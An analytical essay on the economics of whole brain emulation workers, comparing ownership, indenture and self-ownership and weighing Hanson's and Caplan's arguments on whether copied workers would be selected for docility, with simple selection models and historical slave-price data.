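# Docile or self-motivated: which emulated workers each labor regime would favor

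## Emulated workers and the three ways they might be held

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Because an em is software, anyone with the file and enough computing power could run a million copies. If copies of a few people could fill most jobs, whoever chose those people would determine the character of the workforce.

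Three writers have done the most to work out who would be chosen as emulated workers. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about emulations since 1994 and published a book on them in 2016. Bryan Caplan, also an economist there, read the book and objected that most emulations would be slaves with very little personality. In 2010, Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied what related copies would be willing to do for one another.

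### From one brain to many workers

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) described how a brain emulation could be made. Researchers would first learn how small brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state in response to the signals they receive. They would then take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer would run the assembled model, and if the models of the units were good enough, it would respond to the same inputs as the original brain would. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Max Schons, who led a recent report on the field, explains that an emulation reproduces the architecture that gave rise to the behavior, whereas a language model imitates some of the behavior by other means. No human emulation exists. The largest brain map so far, by number of neurons, covers the 166,000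 in a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe modeling the 86 billion in a human brain as still out of reach.

Hanson compares emulating a mind to porting a program to a new machine without understanding its code. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), engineers have found some useful tweaks to emulated minds but can't reorganize them, so a firm that wants a certain kind of worker mostly has to find a person like that and copy them. The saved mind that working copies start from is called the template, and all the copies descended from one scanned person make up a clan.

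Copying also pushes wages down. Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and she would keep her own job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that it could earn some minimum income. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware. As long as lawyers' wages are above that minimum, she keeps agreeing, and each copy adds another contract lawyer to the market. Even if most other lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones would be enough to lower wages, provided they couldn't conspire to keep them up. The wage drops to about the lowest that any of them accepts, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of her.

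The argument fits in one line. Let c be the yearly cost of running an emulation, meaning its hardware, energy and services. Let r be a mind's reservation wage, the lowest pay at which it agrees to work or to be copied, and let r_min be the lowest reservation wage among the minds that can do the job equally well. Copying then continues until the wage w reaches

w = max(c, r_min).

Suppose running an emulation costs $10 a year and the going wage is $100, the figures Hanson uses in the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*. If most capable lawyers insist on $60 but one would take $15, her copies multiply until the wage falls to about $15. If she would take $5, the wage stops falling at $10, because a copy that can't pay for its hardware doesn't run. In both cases, the typical lawyer's preferences don't affect the wage.

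The cost c can also change. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) describes a growing population of copies bidding up the price of computing while their wages fall sharply, until they earn a subsistence wage that covers only what an emulation needs in order to run. Hanson's estimate in *The Age of Em* is a little less severe. He estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Emulations this poor need not experience hunger, sickness or pain, but they do work most of the time. The estimate assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing with each other, as Hanson states in a passage Caplan quoted on Econlib.

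Supply and demand determine the price at which workers trade but not who owns them, as Hanson told Gizmodo. Ownership does change the formula, though. An owner can copy a worker without anyone's consent, so r_min drops out and c is the only floor. The owner pays c, collects w and keeps the difference, which is $90 a year at the prices above. Hanson thinks a gap like that would tempt people to copy minds in secret and force them to work, and that near-subsistence wages would remove most of the temptation. How much they remove depends on where wages settle. At the top of the factor-of-four range, an owner who paid only for hardware and utilities would still keep three quarters of the wage, before paying for any training or guards.

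### Five rights over a worker

The words "slave" and "free" are too coarse to describe the ways emulated workers might be held. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* (2016), a blog post replying to Caplan, begins by distinguishing three property rights over a person: control of their pain, their actions and their income. Different people can hold these rights. We usually call a person a "slave" when someone else holds all three.

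Emulations involve two more rights, the first of which is the right to copy them. The owner of a human slave could claim the slave's children but could not produce a second adult with the same skills and memories. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload (the older word for an emulation), millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves under torture. The right to copy also covers deletion, since whoever can start and stop copies decides how many are running.

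The other is the right to alter it. Hanson imagined crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which an experimenter could apply repeatedly from an identical starting point. Shulman adds simulated neurosurgery and genetic changes, and describes how to make progress with them by trying variations on thousands or millions of copies, building the next template from whichever performed best, and deleting the rest. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation named Emma in a laboratory that confines her, watches her and modifies her goals. Emma is a composite of thousands of volunteers' scans, but a laboratory could do the same things to an emulation of one person.

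Three regimes divide the five rights differently.

| Right over | Ownership | Indenture | Self-ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions | Owner | Creditor for a term, or the emulation if it owes only money | Emulation |
| Income | Owner | Divided until the debt is clear | Emulation |
| Pain | Owner | Creditor, if anyone, and in rare cases | Emulation |
| Copying | Owner | Whatever the contract provides | Emulation or its clan |
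| Alteration | Owner | Whatever the contract provides | Emulation or its clan |

Under indenture, an emulation owes labor or payments for a term, usually to repay the cost of its creation. The last two rows of that column are vague because human indentures never had to cover whether a master could copy an apprentice, which leaves no settled practice to draw on.

There is also a problem with the words "or its clan". Hanson expected some copy families to decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their prices up, so an individual copy would no longer be free to make more. Such a clan owns itself in the sense that no outsider controls it, but any single member might have little more say over its own copying than a slave has, although the people deciding would at least be its near-duplicates.

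### Hanson's four packages

Rights over human workers have tended to come in bundles. *The Future of Slavery* groups them into four bundles, which don't exactly match the three regimes.

In the "full control" package, the worker decides almost nothing. The owner threatens pain, and often inflicts it, to make the worker do specific things the worker dislikes. Hanson's examples are rowing a galley, mining silver, picking cotton and advancing on a simple front line.

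"Mixed control" lets the worker decide many details of the job, uses pain rarely, and leaves the worker some spare income or status. Slaves sometimes saved this income to buy their freedom. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves, for slaves who had good chances to sabotage or escape, and in complex jobs that needed judgment or creativity. The worker is still legally owned, but daily life is close to that of an ordinary job. Hanson makes the same comparison, noting that free people have often accepted these terms for short periods and that the main difference is how easily they can change jobs. An owned emulation might therefore spend its days much as a free one does, unless it tried to leave.

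Under "debt," the worker has a loan to pay off but mostly chooses its own job, location and living arrangements. Sharecropping, where the owner takes a percentage of what the worker earns, is similar, and slaves in southern US cities commonly paid a mix of a fixed sum and a percentage. Most indenture falls under debt, but not all of it. Hanson counts historical apprenticeship and indentured servitude as cases of people selling themselves into slavery for a limited time, and such a servant could be under mixed or even full control until the term ended. An indentured emulation might therefore live as it liked while it repaid what it owed, or it might have to obey orders.

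The last is "ransom," in which the owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates. The rights often become a debt, owed to someone better placed to motivate and monitor the worker. Ransom is a transition from ownership to self-ownership, often with a period of indenture in between. The obvious buyer for an emulation would be its own clan.

Hanson based these packages on the history of human slavery, and they cover only pain, actions and income. They leave out control over templates and edited copies, which matters a good deal for emulations. An emulation on the debt package might choose its own employer and keep most of its pay, while the lender holds its template and may run edited versions of it. By Hanson's three rights, that emulation is nearly free. Yet the lender can still decide what most of its clan will be like, which is about as much influence over the workforce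 as an owner could want.

### Traits that the debate runs together

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Caplan asks why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, whom he describes as "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. That description combines at least two traits, and someone choosing whom to copy could want one without the other.

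The first is docility, which has three parts: readiness to obey, readiness to accept changes to one's own mind, and not resisting coercion. A person can have one of these without the others. A career soldier may follow every lawful order but still fight anyone who tried to rewrite his loyalties. Someone else might gladly accept an edit that removed their need for sleep but be very bad at taking instructions.

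Self-motivation means working hard without being forced, because one wants the work or what it brings. It differs from the disposition to bargain, which is the tendency to hold out for better terms. Suppose a firm is choosing among four contract lawyers. Ana drafts agreements for pleasure and signs whatever offer she gets. Beth enjoys drafting just as much, but she knows a rival firm needs her and won't start until the pay doubles. Carla finds contracts tedious, but she does exactly what her supervisor asks and never mentions money. Dora also finds them tedious, and she holds out for higher pay.

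Docility is separate from these differences. Ana might be Caplan's humble workaholic, or she might quit immediately if the firm proposed to edit her. Beth could haggle for a month and then obey every clause of the contract she signed, including one that permits edits. An owner and a free market could both select Ana, for different reasons. Whether Carla is selected depends on the regime, since she has little to offer anyone who can't command her.

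There is some evidence that docility and drive are separate in real people. Psychologists often describe personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In a quick review of the literature for *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson found docility grouped with words like "submissive" and "pliant" under the heading of passivity, which goes most strongly with neuroticism, and also with higher agreeableness and lower openness. The workers Hanson expects in *The Age of Em* are also agreeable, but they are conscientious, not neurotic, and tend to be workaholics. They flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than people do today, but they also ask more directly for what they want, so they combine deference with bargaining. This evidence is thin, because Hanson found no data on docility among slaves, and a questionnaire about passivity doesn't measure whether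 someone would let another person edit their mind.

Under ownership, selection would favor docility, because an owner who holds all five rights gets the most use out of a mind that doesn't contest them. Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable. Under self-ownership, a mind spreads only if it agrees to be copied and its copies earn enough to cover their costs, so selection would favor self-motivation and possibly skill at bargaining. Indenture should fall between the two, depending on which rights the creditor gets.

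Hanson rejects the first half of this, at least in Caplan's strong form. He found little emphasis on docility in the literature on choosing employees or on choosing slaves. Shulman's work complicates both halves. He describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A member that accepts deletion whenever the group needs its hardware is about as compliant as a worker can be, but it serves the group's aims and might never obey an outside owner who didn't share them.

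## How copying turns a buyer's choice into the character of a workforce

When Hanson asked readers to judge how accurate his book was, Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no simple standard academic theory covers that. He is right that no such theory exists, but the choice has to be made in ordered steps, from scanning a brain to deciding which copies to copy again, and different people have a say at each step.

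### From volunteer to template

Making the first emulations requires human brains to scan, and Hanson assumes that early scans destroy the brain. In *The Future of Slavery*, the first people scanned are high earners at the peak of their careers, who volunteer in a world that forbids slavery. The most promising young children are scanned soon after. In 1994, Hanson had doubted that early technology could scan a child's brain and then correctly model how it develops. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, he suggested that many of the first emulations might instead come from cryonics patients, people whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them later, if permission to dissect and experiment on their brains were easier to get. High earners can refuse a scan, but children depend on their parents to refuse for them, and cryonics patients who left no instructions can't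 be asked.

Enough people might agree. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

The next step is testing, starting with whether the emulation works at all. Hanson expected models that were almost good enough, but got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, to go crazy or attempt suicide. Trials on the job would follow. Caplan (2016) describes an owner starting a few dozen copies, making their survival depend on how well they do, and recording the results. The owner then knows what every other copy can do and can threaten any that falls short. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, objected that this works only if tasks are fairly uniform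 and stay that way over long stretches of the emulations' time. A trial might show how quickly a copy drafts a standard lease, but reveal much less about how it would handle an unforeseen dispute. A self-owning clan could run similar trials on willing members, with the same limit.

The labor regime determines who picks the template for copying. Under ownership, the owner does. Under indenture, the lender has a large say, and Hanson predicted in 1994 that investors would look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", since they would be the most likely to repay. Under self-ownership, clans decide which of their members to copy, and customers decide whom to hire. Picking a template also means picking a moment in that person's life. Shulman points out that people's productivity varies dramatically with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so a firm could save an emulation's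 state regularly and make copies from its best hour. An owner who cared about obedience could instead make copies from the hour in which the worker was most cooperative.

The number of copies made depends mostly on how much work buyers want done. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects most emulations to come from a few hundred well-known clans, with a few of them dominating each occupation. He compares occupations to products in a shop. In data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, a few big firms held most of the market in most product categories, though no brand had more than 75% of its category. He thinks probably no clan would make up more than a third of all emulations. In a workforce of a trillion, a clan with a tenth of the workers would still repeat one person's temperament 100 billion times.

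Finally, the best performers become templates for the next copies. When a cattle breeder selects the best animals, their calves inherit only part of their advantage over the herd, whereas a copy starts with everything its template had, including its values. But copies of one person are identical at first, so a buyer can select among them only for differences produced by training, experience and edits. The initial choice among different people is therefore likely to matter most, and later rounds of selection refine it.

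The choice of whom to copy may also be hard to reverse. Shulman expects some improvements to work only on the mind they were developed for, which would help the lineage already ahead. Hanson also suggested in a 1994 essay that the earliest emulations may have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. If scanning is very expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

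### Why one docile person would be enough

An employer who insisted on unusually docile human workers would soon run out of them. If only one capable lawyer in a million would put up with being owned, a law firm couldn't staff itself with such people. It could with emulations, because it would need to find only one such lawyer to copy.

Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved a single productive emulation, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, warn that something similar could happen with workers who consent. An unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if there were market demand for such compliance. This is one of their reasons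 for thinking that informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds. The fact that most people would hate to live this way is little reassurance, because most people wouldn't be among those copied to fill the workforce.

The cost of finding the right person hardly matters once there are enough copies. If a firm spends $100 million to find, scan and train one docile lawyer and then runs 100 million copies, that spending adds $1 to the cost of each copy.

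Demand limits the size of the docile sector. Suppose docile, owned workers are the cheapest way to do 5% of all work, and free workers are better value for the rest. Then about 5% of the work goes to docile slaves, whether one person or a million are suitable to copy. Hanson thinks something like this is plausible if slavery is legal, since such a large economy would have some jobs suited to full control, but he considers most jobs too complex for it. Caplan's forecast of a mostly enslaved workforce requires most buyers to want such workers for most kinds of work. The two economists can therefore agree about how easy it is to copy a docile person and still disagree about how much of the workforce would be enslaved.

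### The volunteers' veto

Caplan's forecast assumes that most humans won't see emulations as human, and that the people creating them will follow pure self-interest. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that, because the scan destroys the brain, the first people scanned either see emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or are being killed against their will. People with money and successful careers have a lot to lose, and a company that openly planned to enslave them would get no volunteers.

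This argument is good for the first scan but much weaker for the second copy. A volunteer can refuse to be scanned, but after the scan the company has a file. Running it again takes hardware and access, but no further permission from the person who was scanned. The emulation can still refuse to work, which gives it real leverage if it is the only copy running. But an owner with the saved file can delete the emulation that refuses, start another and try a different approach.

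Hanson writes that he can't offer much assurance about attitudes toward slavery because so much changes in his scenario, and he does not claim that the original promise would last forever. If the law changed, the volunteers' templates would already be stored on somebody's computers.

Even with good laws, the promise depends on how secure the files are. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open emulation technology would be safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favor the first view. Bostrom and Shulman note that an abuser could copy a digital mind without its consent, unseen on a computer, and conclude that society must be able to monitor even privately owned machines that could hold such minds.

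But a single stolen template may be enough to start a slave sector. Suppose there are 1,000 templates, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that thieves get at least one in the first year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over five years it is more than 99%. A theft would remove the volunteers' veto as an obstacle, though the thief would still have to find buyers and hide a great many computers from inspectors.

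Consent might also be easier to get the second time. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that some people would agree to copying with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy. The obvious candidates were egoists who don't identify with their copies, though anyone who thinks that way should regard a destructive scan as suicide. But a person could accept the scan because the emulation would carry on their life, and then, as an emulation, feel no concern for a second copy running alongside them. Shulman draws the same distinction between caring about one's future selves and caring about their siblings. The first emulation's veto protects later copies only while that emulation cares about them and controls the file.

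The veto still matters after a theft or a change of owner, because the thief or new owner gets the minds that volunteered. The first round of scanning favors successful people who expected good treatment, not docile ones. If the first few dozen did fill almost every job, an owner who took them over would have slaves poorly suited to slavery, and would need to scan other people or alter the minds already on file.

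### Illustration: a lineage with a 10% edge

A new lineage doesn't need to be popular at first. Suppose a more docile clan makes up 1 in 1,000 emulations, and its numbers grow by a factor 10% larger than everyone else's in every round of copying, so it multiplies by 2.2 when the others double. This could happen because its members do more work per dollar, or because owners prefer them.

Let p be the clan's starting share, g its edge and n the number of rounds. The ratio of clan members to everyone else begins at p/(1 − p), and each round multiplies it by 1 + g. The clan reaches half the population when the ratio reaches 1, so

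n = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln(1 + g).

With p = 0.001 and g = 0.1, this is 6.907/0.0953, or 72.5, so the clan passes half of the population in round 73. Its share stays small for a long time, reaching only about 1% after 24 rounds and about 9% after 48. Another 73 rounds after the halfway point would take it to 99.9%.

The clan's starting share matters less than its edge. A clan that begins as one in a million needs 145 rounds, about twice the original clan's 73. With an edge of 1% instead of 10%, the original clan needs about 695. If each round took a month, Hanson's estimate of how long an emulation economy would take to double, 73 rounds would last about six years.

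The weak assumption is that a lineage's advantage stays constant. This nearly holds in Shulman's competitive market, where wages barely cover running costs, so even a modestly more productive lineage can outbid the others for hardware. But a clan of superb contract lawyers may have no advantage in plumbing, and rivals may copy whatever training made it better. Hanson's guess that no clan would exceed a third of the population implies that something limits a clan's growth. Several docile clans could still fill most jobs together if buyers in each occupation preferred docility.

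### Illustration: the price of docility

A buyer who wants a docile worker also wants one who is good at the job, but the most docile person in a large group is unlikely to be the best at it. How much ability must the buyer give up to get docility?

Suppose ability A and docility D each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the pool of people. We assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. The buyer scores each person using S = aA + dD, where a and d are the weights on ability and docility, and picks the highest scorer among N people.

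The highest of N independent draws from a standard bell curve has an expected value, m, of about 3.24 when N is 1,000 and about 4.86 when N is a million. The standard deviation of S is √(a² + d² + 2ρad), so the winner's score is on average m times that. For jointly normal traits, expected ability rises in a straight line with the score, and its slope is the covariance of A and S, which is a + ρd, divided by the variance of S. Multiplying the slope by the winner's average score gives

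expected ability = m(a + ρd) / √(a² + d² + 2ρad).

Swapping a and d on top gives the winner's expected docility. With equal weights, both come to m√((1 + ρ)/2).

| Weight on ability : docility | Correlation | Best of 1,000: ability, docility | Best of a million: ability, docility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability only | 0 | 3.2, 0 | 4.9, 0 |
| Ability only | −0.3 | 3.2, −1.0 | 4.9, −1.5 |
| 4 : 1 | 0 | 3.1, 0.8 | 4.7, 1.2 |
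| 4 : 1 | −0.3 | 3.1, −0.2 | 4.7, −0.3 |
| Equal | 0 | 2.3, 2.3 | 3.4, 3.4 |
| Equal | −0.3 | 1.9, 1.9 | 2.9, 2.9 |

If the traits are independent, a buyer who weights them equally when choosing from a million people gives up about 1.4 standard deviations of ability. The chosen worker is still slightly more able than the best of 1,000 people picked on ability alone. If the traits have a correlation of −0.3, the loss rises to about 2.0 standard deviations and the worker is less able than the best of 1,000. The buyer would then need a pool of more than 25 million to match that person's ability.

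A buyer who wants only a little more docility gives up much less ability. If the buyer weights ability over docility by 4 to 1, the worker has less than 0.2 standard deviations less ability and about 1.2 more docility than one chosen purely on ability, whichever of the two correlations holds. If the correlation is −0.3, though, that gain only brings the worker back to roughly average docility, because choosing purely on ability would have produced someone unusually hard to manage. The real correlation is unknown. Even its sign is unclear from the traits Hanson found alongside docility, because neurotic people are less productive, while agreeableness may help.

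Some buyers would set a minimum for docility instead of giving it a weight. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that if a large fraction of people already have a trait, selecting for it takes little "selection power". This holds in the same model. If half of the million people are docile enough, and docility is independent of ability, the buyer chooses the ablest of 500,000 and gets an ability of 4.7 instead of 4.9. If only 1 in 1,000 is docile enough, the buyer chooses from 1,000 people and gets 3.2.

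These figures overstate what the buyer can get, because they assume perfect tests. Nobody is going to destroy a million brains by scanning them to find one good worker, so the buyer has to rely on tests of living people. If a test correlates at 0.5 with real ability, the top scorer in a million has an expected ability only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Trials on copies are more informative, but they can only compare people who have already been scanned. Bell curves are also least reliable at the extremes, where this buyer is looking.

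Volunteers' power to refuse a scan also limits how able a worker an owner can get. Suppose a million people would accept a destructive scan if they expected good treatment, but only 1,000 of them, no more or less able than the rest, would accept it on an owner's terms. An honest owner's best pick then has an ability of 3.2, while a firm offering freedom can get 4.9. An owner who acquires a copy of the free firm's worker closes that gap at once, if the worker performs as well under orders as it did for itself.

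## Why owners might copy the most compliant minds

An owner who picks a docile worker over a more able one gives up some output. In return, Caplan argues, the owner saves the cost of forcing the worker to work.

Caplan developed this answer in several blog posts in June and July 2016. Hanson had summarized him as saying that all emulations would be fully slaves with no human personality. Caplan replied that he couldn't remember writing anything like that, but would say that a large majority are likely to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". An emulation that drew a wage and had some legal rights might still count as "effectively" a slave if it couldn't leave. Caplan added that he wasn't confident enough about the details to describe them.

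### Caplan's five premises

The argument starts from Caplan's view that human empathy evolved mainly to help humans cooperate with each other, leaving a mild feeling for other mammals and not much for anything else. He therefore expects that neither most people nor the law will see emulations as human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he goes further and expects people to treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game. His evidence is *The Twilight Zone*, where attitudes flip as soon as someone who looks human turns out to be a machine. This is weak evidence, because the scriptwriters could make attitudes flip whenever the plot needed it. Caplan also doubts that emulations would be conscious, and people who share that doubt would have much less reason to object to how owners treated them.

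His second premise is that humans will be in control at first. They will choose which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in. If neither conscience nor law stops them, they will do whatever pays best, and slavery will be one of the options. Volunteers can refuse to be scanned, which limits this at first, but refusing doesn't help much once someone else has the file.

Even if owners could enslave workers, they might not gain from it. Caplan's third premise is that, morals and law aside, an owner's only selfish reason to treat workers better than slaves is not knowing how much they can do. On Econlib (2016), he gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and then has to kill 90% of the slaves.

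A milder threat has the same problem. Suppose a planter's field hands differ in how much cotton they can pick in a day, from 60 to 140 pounds with an average of 100, and the planter can't tell who can pick how much. If the planter sets a quota of 60 pounds, nobody who tries will be punished, but everyone can stop at 60, so the planter gets 60% of what they could pick. With a higher quota, the planter gets more from the strong pickers but punishes the weak ones for missing a target they can't reach. Caplan thinks this is why owners often added cash and better treatment to their threats.

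The fourth premise is that copying removes this ignorance, because an owner can test a few copies to learn what the rest can do. If copies of one picker all manage between 98 and 102 pounds, the owner can set a quota of 98 and collect 98% of what they can pick without punishing any of them for lack of ability. The owner would still have to punish copies that slacked off, and in his first post on the book Caplan says the best way to make threats of punishment credible is to carry them out without mercy. But the owner wouldn't have to punish copies often. Caplan thinks threats would work on complex jobs too, and cites the fear that drove Stalin's nuclear scientists.

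Caplan also applies this premise to history. He agrees that slaves in skilled trades and in cities were better off than field hands, but he thinks this was because their owners knew little about how productive these slaves were. Hanson thinks it was because complex work requires incentives. If Caplan is right, an owner with good information about how productive his copied artisans were would have no reason to give them privileges.

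Caplan sees little reason for humans to loosen their control over emulations later, because treating them well would cost more as the emulation economy grows. He also doesn't expect emulations to organize a revolt or pose a serious threat to humanity, because owners would breed them for docility, as farmers have bred animals.

But preventing a revolt benefits all the owners, including any who copied brilliant and difficult people, so each owner would like the others to choose docile workers. Without a law requiring docile workers, self-interest would therefore produce less docility than owners as a group want.

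### What docility saves

An owner's yearly profit from one emulation is

profit = output − running cost − cost of securing compliance,

or π = y − c − k. Here y is the market value of the work and c, as before, is the running cost. The last term, k, is everything the owner spends or loses because the worker might not do as it's told. It includes surveillance, punishments, sabotage, and the hours that go by while a worker refuses to start.

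Docility lowers k. It doesn't change c, because a docile mind and a defiant one need the same hardware. So if an owner compares a docile worker (d) with an abler but less willing one (a), the docile worker is more profitable when

k_a − k_d > y_a − y_d.

Suppose c is again $10 a year. The abler lawyer produces $100 of work but costs $25 to keep in line, which leaves the owner $65 after subtracting c. The docile lawyer produces only $85 but costs $5 to keep in line, which leaves $70. The owner would prefer the docile lawyer unless her output fell below $80. If the abler lawyer cost only $10 to keep in line, the docile one would need to produce at least $95 to be as profitable.

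In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan describes how owners of docile slaves don't have to spend resources on torturing and scaring them into compliance.

But that explanation is hard to combine with what Caplan says about threats. The better threats work, the less an owner gains from docility. If the owner can learn from trials what each copy can do, and can get nearly all of it with a threat he rarely carries out, then k is small for everyone. He should then copy the ablest lawyer he can find, docile or not. Docility is worth a lot only when coercion is expensive or often fails, and Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would become such a priority only if rebellion were frequent and costly. So Caplan's case that emulations would be slaves partly weakens his case that they would be robot-like. Both could still be true if coercion works well enough to be worth using but is fairly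 expensive.

How much docility an owner wants also depends on how much ability they must give up to get it. In the earlier model of choosing from a million people, suppose ability and docility are independent and each standard deviation of ability adds $10 to yearly output. An owner who weights ability over docility by 4 to 1 gets a worker 1.2 standard deviations more docile than average, and about $1.50 less output a year than choosing on ability alone. Weighting the two equally raises docility to 3.4 standard deviations above average, but the loss grows to about $14. Mild docility costs so little that almost any owner would want it. Extreme docility is worth choosing only if it saves the owner about $13 more a year than mild docility does.

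Owners can also make docile workers instead of finding them. Caplan's historical example is the "breakers", to whom owners sent rebellious slaves to be made docile. A planter had to do this for each person, but an owner of emulations could do it once for each template and spread the cost over all the copies. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* suggests that an owner could raise one emulation under very harsh punishment, copy it, and then only pretend that the punishment would continue. An owner who did this could start with the ablest person available, as long as the treatment didn't ruin the skills he wanted.

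In qntm's short story "Lena", a cooperative brain scan becomes the standard template. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, describes the story as a mock Wikipedia article about the first brain scan, MMAcevedo, which becomes popular in 2031 and falls out of use only after the 22nd century. Its copies do jobs like driving and warehouse work, and the story's bland jargon includes the phrase "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours". In the online discussion *Lena by qntm*, a reader points out that the operators repeat a "cooperation protocol" every time they start a copy, when they could have run it once and saved the result, as a profit-seeking owner would presumably notice. The same reader takes the story as a parable about slavery and labor rights, not a prediction, and mentions that qntm later wrote a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading".

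When wages are close to subsistence, even a small k matters. Another comment on *The Future of Slavery* considers emulations that earn only 0.1% more than they cost to run. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run, the owner's surplus is one cent, and spending one cent on monitoring would use it up. The commenter concludes that emulations' best protection against slavery is the difficulty of spending anything on monitoring or punishment and still making money.

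I would be less reassured if I were an unusually docile person, because a mind that needs no monitoring still earns its owner the one-cent surplus. Thin margins would make slavery rarer but also make docility nearly a requirement for the remaining slaves. The commenter also notes that a 0.1% fall in revenue would wipe out the surplus, so these slaves would have to work almost exactly as well as free emulations.

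### Minds that like to serve

Nick Bostrom's version involves hardly any coercion. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group post on part of chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), artificial minds might live much as slaves do even if nobody legally owns them, and selection might favor minds that like living that way.

This would suit an employer better than Caplan's version. A worker who likes serving has a low k without any threats, and might work as hard as a free one. An employer who found one such person with the right skills might not have to give up any output for obedience. The employer also wouldn't need slavery to be legal, since the worker would sign the contract willingly.

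But someone who loved working for one company might fight hard against being moved to its rival, so an owner who wanted to sell copies to many buyers might do better with someone who didn't care much who they worked for.

In the reading group, one commenter called it fanciful to select people for their willingness to donate everything to an employer. In a competitive economy with low wages, they said, what matters is whether someone will make new copies knowing that they'll earn very little. Another replied that people in such an economy would also consent to extensive modification of their minds and experiments on them. If the alternative was starvation, this second commenter argued, a guarantee that they wouldn't be left in abject pain would probably be enough.

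One answer to this is that workers on near-subsistence wages have little to donate, so employers wouldn't bother to select for willingness to donate. This doesn't address modifications. An employer might still want to change the mind of a worker with no money to spare, and an edit that lowers k by $5 a year is worth $5 million a year across a million copies. Permission to edit a template could therefore be worth far more to an employer than anything the worker earns.

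People who agree to be edited because they would otherwise starve may be desperate rather than docile, so employers could find willing people without looking for an unusual temperament. It is less clear how desperate emulations would get. Hanson points out in *The Future of Slavery* that an emulation whose income falls can run more slowly and stay free, an option no starving human has. This would help only emulations that controlled their own speed and could still find work at the slower speed.

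The group also disagreed about whether this would be slavery. One commenter argued that even poor emulations would live in surroundings we'd see as luxurious. Another thought that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ones who were indifferent and put all their attention into their jobs. If so, competition could produce something like Caplan's humble workaholics even without owners.

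### What slave buyers paid for

If docility is worth money to owners, people who bought human slaves should have paid more for docile ones. Hanson's review of the literature found no data on this. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that the review was too quick and that some of Hanson's statements were wrong. For example, Hanson wrote that slaves were about 10% of the population of the US South, but they were 32% in 1860, according to census figures in the economist Jenny Bourne's survey of American slavery. Bourne also lists temperament among the characteristics that affected a slave's price, but doesn't give a figure for its effect.

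Slave prices are well documented. Kotlikoff (1979), in *The Structure of Slave Prices in New Orleans, 1804 to 1862*, used a sample of invoices for more than 5,700 people sold in the city, partly to study how competitive and economically "rational" the slave system was. In the price data Hanson reviewed, buyers paid more for men, people with artisan skills, and people whose sellers guaranteed that they weren't sick and wouldn't run away.

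In *Measuring Slavery in 2020 Dollars*, Williamson and Cain give the size of some of these effects, drawing on a 1989 book by the economic historian Robert Fogel.

| Characteristic | Effect on price |
| --- | --- |
| Blacksmith | +55% |
| Carpenter | +45% |
| Cook | +20% |
| Other domestic skills | +15% |
| Physical impairment | −30% |
| A vice such as drinking | −50% |
| Known runaway | −60% |
| Crippled | −60% |

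Buyers discounted a known runaway as heavily as someone who was crippled. If the effects multiply, a blacksmith known to run away would have sold for 1.55 × 0.40, or 62% of the price of an ordinary worker. Willingness to stay could therefore matter more to a buyer than a valuable trade.

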